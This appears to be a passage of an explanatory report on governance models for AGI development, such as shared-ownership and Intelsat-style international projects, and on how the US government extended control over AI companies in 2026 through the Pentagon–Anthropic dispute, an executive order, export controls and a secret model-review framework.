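*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but commit not to seize them. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. If there were one, the government could waive antitrust law, restrict rivals' access to chips and let the chosen company buy its competitors. This would effectively merge the companies while keeping private shareholders.

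Bostrom argued that established property law would be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. Wealthy and influential investors would defend the company against seizure, and the company and the government would each be able to resist the other. The company could also place data centers abroad and give a group of countries switches to shut down its American ones if the US government took it over. Bostrom compared ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide. He estimated that global stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal.

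Owning shares is different from having control, however. In Bostrom's own example, founder shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Protections that make it hard for the government to seize the company may also make it harder to stop if its own leaders are the danger. Bostrom thought the host government should still be able to block unsafe products and halt development. But he expected events to move too fast for ordinary regulation, so the government might need officials inside the company or a formal partnership with it. Either arrangement would bring back some of the closeness between company and state that worried Davidson and Hadshar.

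William MacAskill, another philosopher, wanted other governments to hold some of the power directly. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out his plan, "Intelsat for AGI". It is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes largely according to their investment. The project would have nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. MacAskill defined AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

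The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights or deciding what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes and the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the rule would work like this:

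| Voting in favor | Share of votes | Founders in favor | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| US and five other founders | 61% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

The US could therefore run the project from day to day and block anything it disliked, but it could not make a major decision alone. The nine founders together would exceed the two-thirds threshold by only a third of a percentage point. If one of the smaller founders dropped out, the rest would need votes from other members.

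The details of the draft weaken this limit. Companies can buy equity but get no votes, so if they bought all of the 23% and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. The only remaining check would then be a requirement that the other founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. As drafted, the treaty might not restrain the US at all, though a final version could easily fix both problems.

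MacAskill's design adds other safeguards to voting. Half of the data centers would be outside the US, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. If the technology allowed it, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole model. These are the most concrete measures in any of the designs for making a powerful project obey. They would still have to work against the US, which would have half the data centers on its own soil and a strong motive to disable the switches.

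He tentatively considered an international project the best feasible option, partly because a monopoly would have time to slow down at dangerous moments. His main doubts were that it would be unusual, might be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He called the note a work in progress and expected many of its details to be wrong.

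Hadshar also viewed this model more favorably than a national project. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she was skeptical of the Manhattan Project model and worried about international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. She preferred an Intelsat-style body that hires several competing developers. MacAskill's text allows either one company or several, and her version would keep some of the rivals who could expose abuse.

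An earlier plan would build up to a shared project slowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a partnership of the US, its allies and private companies that would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and only later absorb the remaining efforts. Participants would get access to scarce AI chips. Governments could test the checks on the partnership's power before it had a monopoly, which is an advantage over creating a monopoly in a single step. But Belfield thought building the institutions he described might take years or decades, and people who expect AGI soon doubt there is that much time.

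In July 2026, Forethought was still asking for someone to write a coup-resistant template for a government-led project. A government would probably create such a project during a crisis and use whatever plan already existed. The template would need a board representing several groups, oversight that works even when the project is secret, mandatory outside audits and an expiry date for special powers. It would also need to guarantee access to the technology, so that no single company controls all of it.

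## Government control without a merger in 2026

Some people support designing a Western merger now because they think one will happen anyway. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that this would make sense if a merger were certain, but doubted that it was. In 2026 the US government took much more control over AI companies than before but left several of them competing. This is some evidence about whether Davidson and Hadshar were right.

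### Is a single project inevitable?

The simplest argument that a single project is inevitable is that training gets more expensive every year, so eventually only one developer may be able to afford it. Forethought replies that rising costs should reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. For example, if each company spends $10 billion on training and customers pay $25 billion in total, two companies with equal shares would get $12.5 billion each and cover their costs. Three would get about $8.3 billion each and lose money.

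This assumes that customers keep paying the same total, but competitors usually cut prices. Davidson and Hadshar also accept that one project might be more efficient, since it would earn the same revenue while paying for training only once. However, markets don't always reach the most efficient outcome, and competition might produce enough innovation to justify the extra spending. They add that antitrust law discourages monopolies, though this is weak protection against a merger the government wants.

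A more worrying argument is that the leading company might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If AI did most of the leader's research, rivals might never catch up. Davidson and Hadshar took this risk very seriously but thought governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, and governments could legally require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles it.

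This last rule would keep rivals at most about a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold each year, and about a month behind if AI research sped up until a tenfold increase took only a month. The permitted lead therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, which is useful. However, one tenfold step might separate a model that assists weapons designers from one that can replace them. The rule would also put powerful model weights in more places where they could be stolen, and regulators would have to know how good the leader's best unreleased model was. Davidson and Hadshar thought such measures could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

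The remaining argument is that governments will not leave AGI in private hands because it is so important to national security. Davidson and Hadshar expected heavy government involvement, but pointed out that defense contracts and public-private partnerships can provide it without a merger.

Hadshar and MacAskill expected a more forceful response if the first AGI project rapidly turned AGI into superintelligence. In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026), they wrote that such a project might in effect become a world government if it could control its systems. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has far more physical force, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to. They therefore expected a private project to end up under government leadership anyway, after a hasty takeover that left other countries out.

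This prediction depends on progress being fast, lasting a long time and needing little help from outside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar said nobody knows whether progress will be like this, and called the note's policy conclusions "weakly held". The prediction is also about the first company to reach AGI, which a government could seize without merging it with the others, though the others might hardly matter by then.

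### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first big confrontation of 2026 was over what the military may do with AI. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the government's terms. Otherwise, the Pentagon might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to take the software without its agreement.

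Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive confirmed both threats in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. It said today's AI was too unreliable for such weapons, but did not rule them out forever. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on Claude being essential to it.

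In a letter dated March 4, the Pentagon carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, so it did not affect most customers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models.

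The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling remained in force. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that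 the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

### Control over who gets new models

In April, Anthropic warned officials that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. The White House prepared an order on advanced AI, shelved it in late May, and issued a nearly identical one on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

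*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. This access period comes before the first limited release, which could be well before the public gets the model.

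The order also states that its section on new models does not authorize compulsory licensing. But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the government used one of them ten days later. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5, its public model, and Mythos 5, a more restricted one. Anthropic switched both off for everyone to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

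In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the technique found minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. If so, a company that hosts AI models can also influence who may use them.

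The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the directive.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote in a launch note, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), customers needed the administration's approval. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

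In July, CNBC reported that the White House was now using a program called Gold Eagle to decide which organizations could access new models from both companies. The report relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

On August 4 the leading companies agreed at the White House to the review framework the June order had called for. The government does not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, where the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favors the big companies that have seen the rules. Open-source developers had mostly been left out, and groups on the left and right wanted the framework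 published. If Stan is right, the government may be reducing the number of serious competitors without intending a merger.

### Ownership and nationalization

The Cairo Review describes most of this as soft nationalization, in which the government controls private AI companies through rules, contracts and pressure without owning them. It expects the US to move in stages:

1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models and let the government test them.
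2. **Conditional permission.** Officials influence who may use a model and whether the company may release it.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop some models in secret for the state, which can direct their computing power and give them priority for chips and electricity.

It expects a takeover only if these fail or after a crisis. The US reached the second stage in June, at least for a while. Parts of the third were already in place, since Amodei said Claude was being used on classified networks and in operational planning. The Cairo Review makes a comparison with the defense industry, where companies stay private but depend on the government. That is close to the arrangement Davidson and Hadshar offered as an alternative to a merger, although they did not describe the government switching off a commercial product in one evening.

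President Trump has considered having the government own part of the leading AI labs. In *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Stan reports that Trump told TIME in September he would not nationalize them. When TIME asked about taking shares, as the government had done with Intel, Trump answered, "I might." OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

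Ownership and merger are separate questions. The government could buy 5% of three companies, or buy them outright, and leave them competing. It could also force them into a single joint venture owned by private investors, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligence, which the Cairo Review reads as early contingency planning. MacAskill and Hadshar's January note is also mainly about who should control AGI. They argued that if the first project might become a world government, it would be better for democratic governments to lead it together, because corporate boards are not designed to govern political power.

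Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes a government takeover seem more natural. The heads of several AI companies have made the comparison to argue for stronger rules, but Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects it. He points out that his chips also run video games and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family, which nobody would do with an atomic bomb. Huang has an interest in selling chips, but he is right that AI has far more civilian uses than a bomb. A merger modeled on the Manhattan Project would put those uses under the same monopoly as the military ones.

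### China's approach

Beijing already has many ways to influence its AI companies without nationalizing them. It can register and review models, allocate computing power, place government orders and give informal instructions. People in Washington often assume that Beijing could nationalize the companies overnight, which the Cairo Review considers partly true but misleading because Beijing has these other options. Beijing prefers to steer the companies because a seizure might drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made them good.

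It might take harder measures if an indispensable company resisted instructions, if AI caused a serious incident, or if American companies crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, according to the article, tighter licensing and compulsory access would probably come before any seizure. The article also reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state. Soft nationalization may therefore cause some of the alarm in China that Forethought expected from a merger.

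The US has meanwhile tried to extend its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Since November 19 it has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centers abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

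If that is accurate, the US can gain time without merging projects. But sanctions that threaten China's computing power carry a risk, because the Cairo Review lists them among the reasons for Beijing to take firmer control.

### How much several companies protect

Events so far fit Davidson and Hadshar's doubts that a merger is inevitable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete, and the US government has intervened without merging them. But two years is a short test, and the forecasts of a merger were mostly about what would happen once AI became much more powerful.

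The events of 2026 give less support to the case for keeping several projects in "Should there be just one Western AGI project?" The paper predicted that government ties would be closest with a single project, but officials influenced the releases of two leading companies within the same month, and then brought the main developers into one secret framework. Three or four companies may be few enough for a determined White House to handle together.

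The existence of several AI companies helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and it could defend Fable 5 by pointing out that a competitor's model could do the same things. But the Pentagon could also buy from someone else. If it demands "any lawful use" from every supplier, one willing company is enough to make another's refusal ineffective. The California court offered protection that does not depend on how many companies there are.

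The government's role matters even more for public access to advanced AI. If officials approve the customers of every leading company, someone they reject cannot go to a competitor instead. Fable 5's quick return suggests that this control was temporary for public models, but it may last for the most capable ones.

None of this shows what a merger would have done. The Pentagon could hardly have blacklisted its only supplier, so a single project might have had more bargaining power than Anthropic. But the government would have had a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. There would also have been no competitor's model to compare with Fable 5 when the government claimed it was unusually dangerous.

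### Could one company pull away?

The best recent evidence on whether one company could gain a decisive lead comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

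The effect on the race depends on whether Anthropic's rivals speed up too. Suppose Anthropic doubled its speed while an equally advanced rival did not. After six months, Anthropic would have made a year's progress at the old speed, and the rival would need another six months to reach the same point. If both doubled their speed, neither would gain on the other, but a rival that started three months behind would then be only six weeks behind, because it would make the same progress in half the time. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

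Doubling once is also different from the runaway process that would produce a decisive advantage, where each improvement makes the next one come faster. Many research tasks are not well specified, and AI may speed those up less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. The redaction suggests that Anthropic knows something its competitors don't, but also that they could copy it.

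METR's finding makes a runaway leader more plausible than it was when Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2024, though OpenAI and Google were still competing with Anthropic in November. The government would not necessarily learn of such a lead from the June order, because the order's threshold depends on how well a model can hack, and a company could pull ahead by automating its research without first offering the government a model to test.
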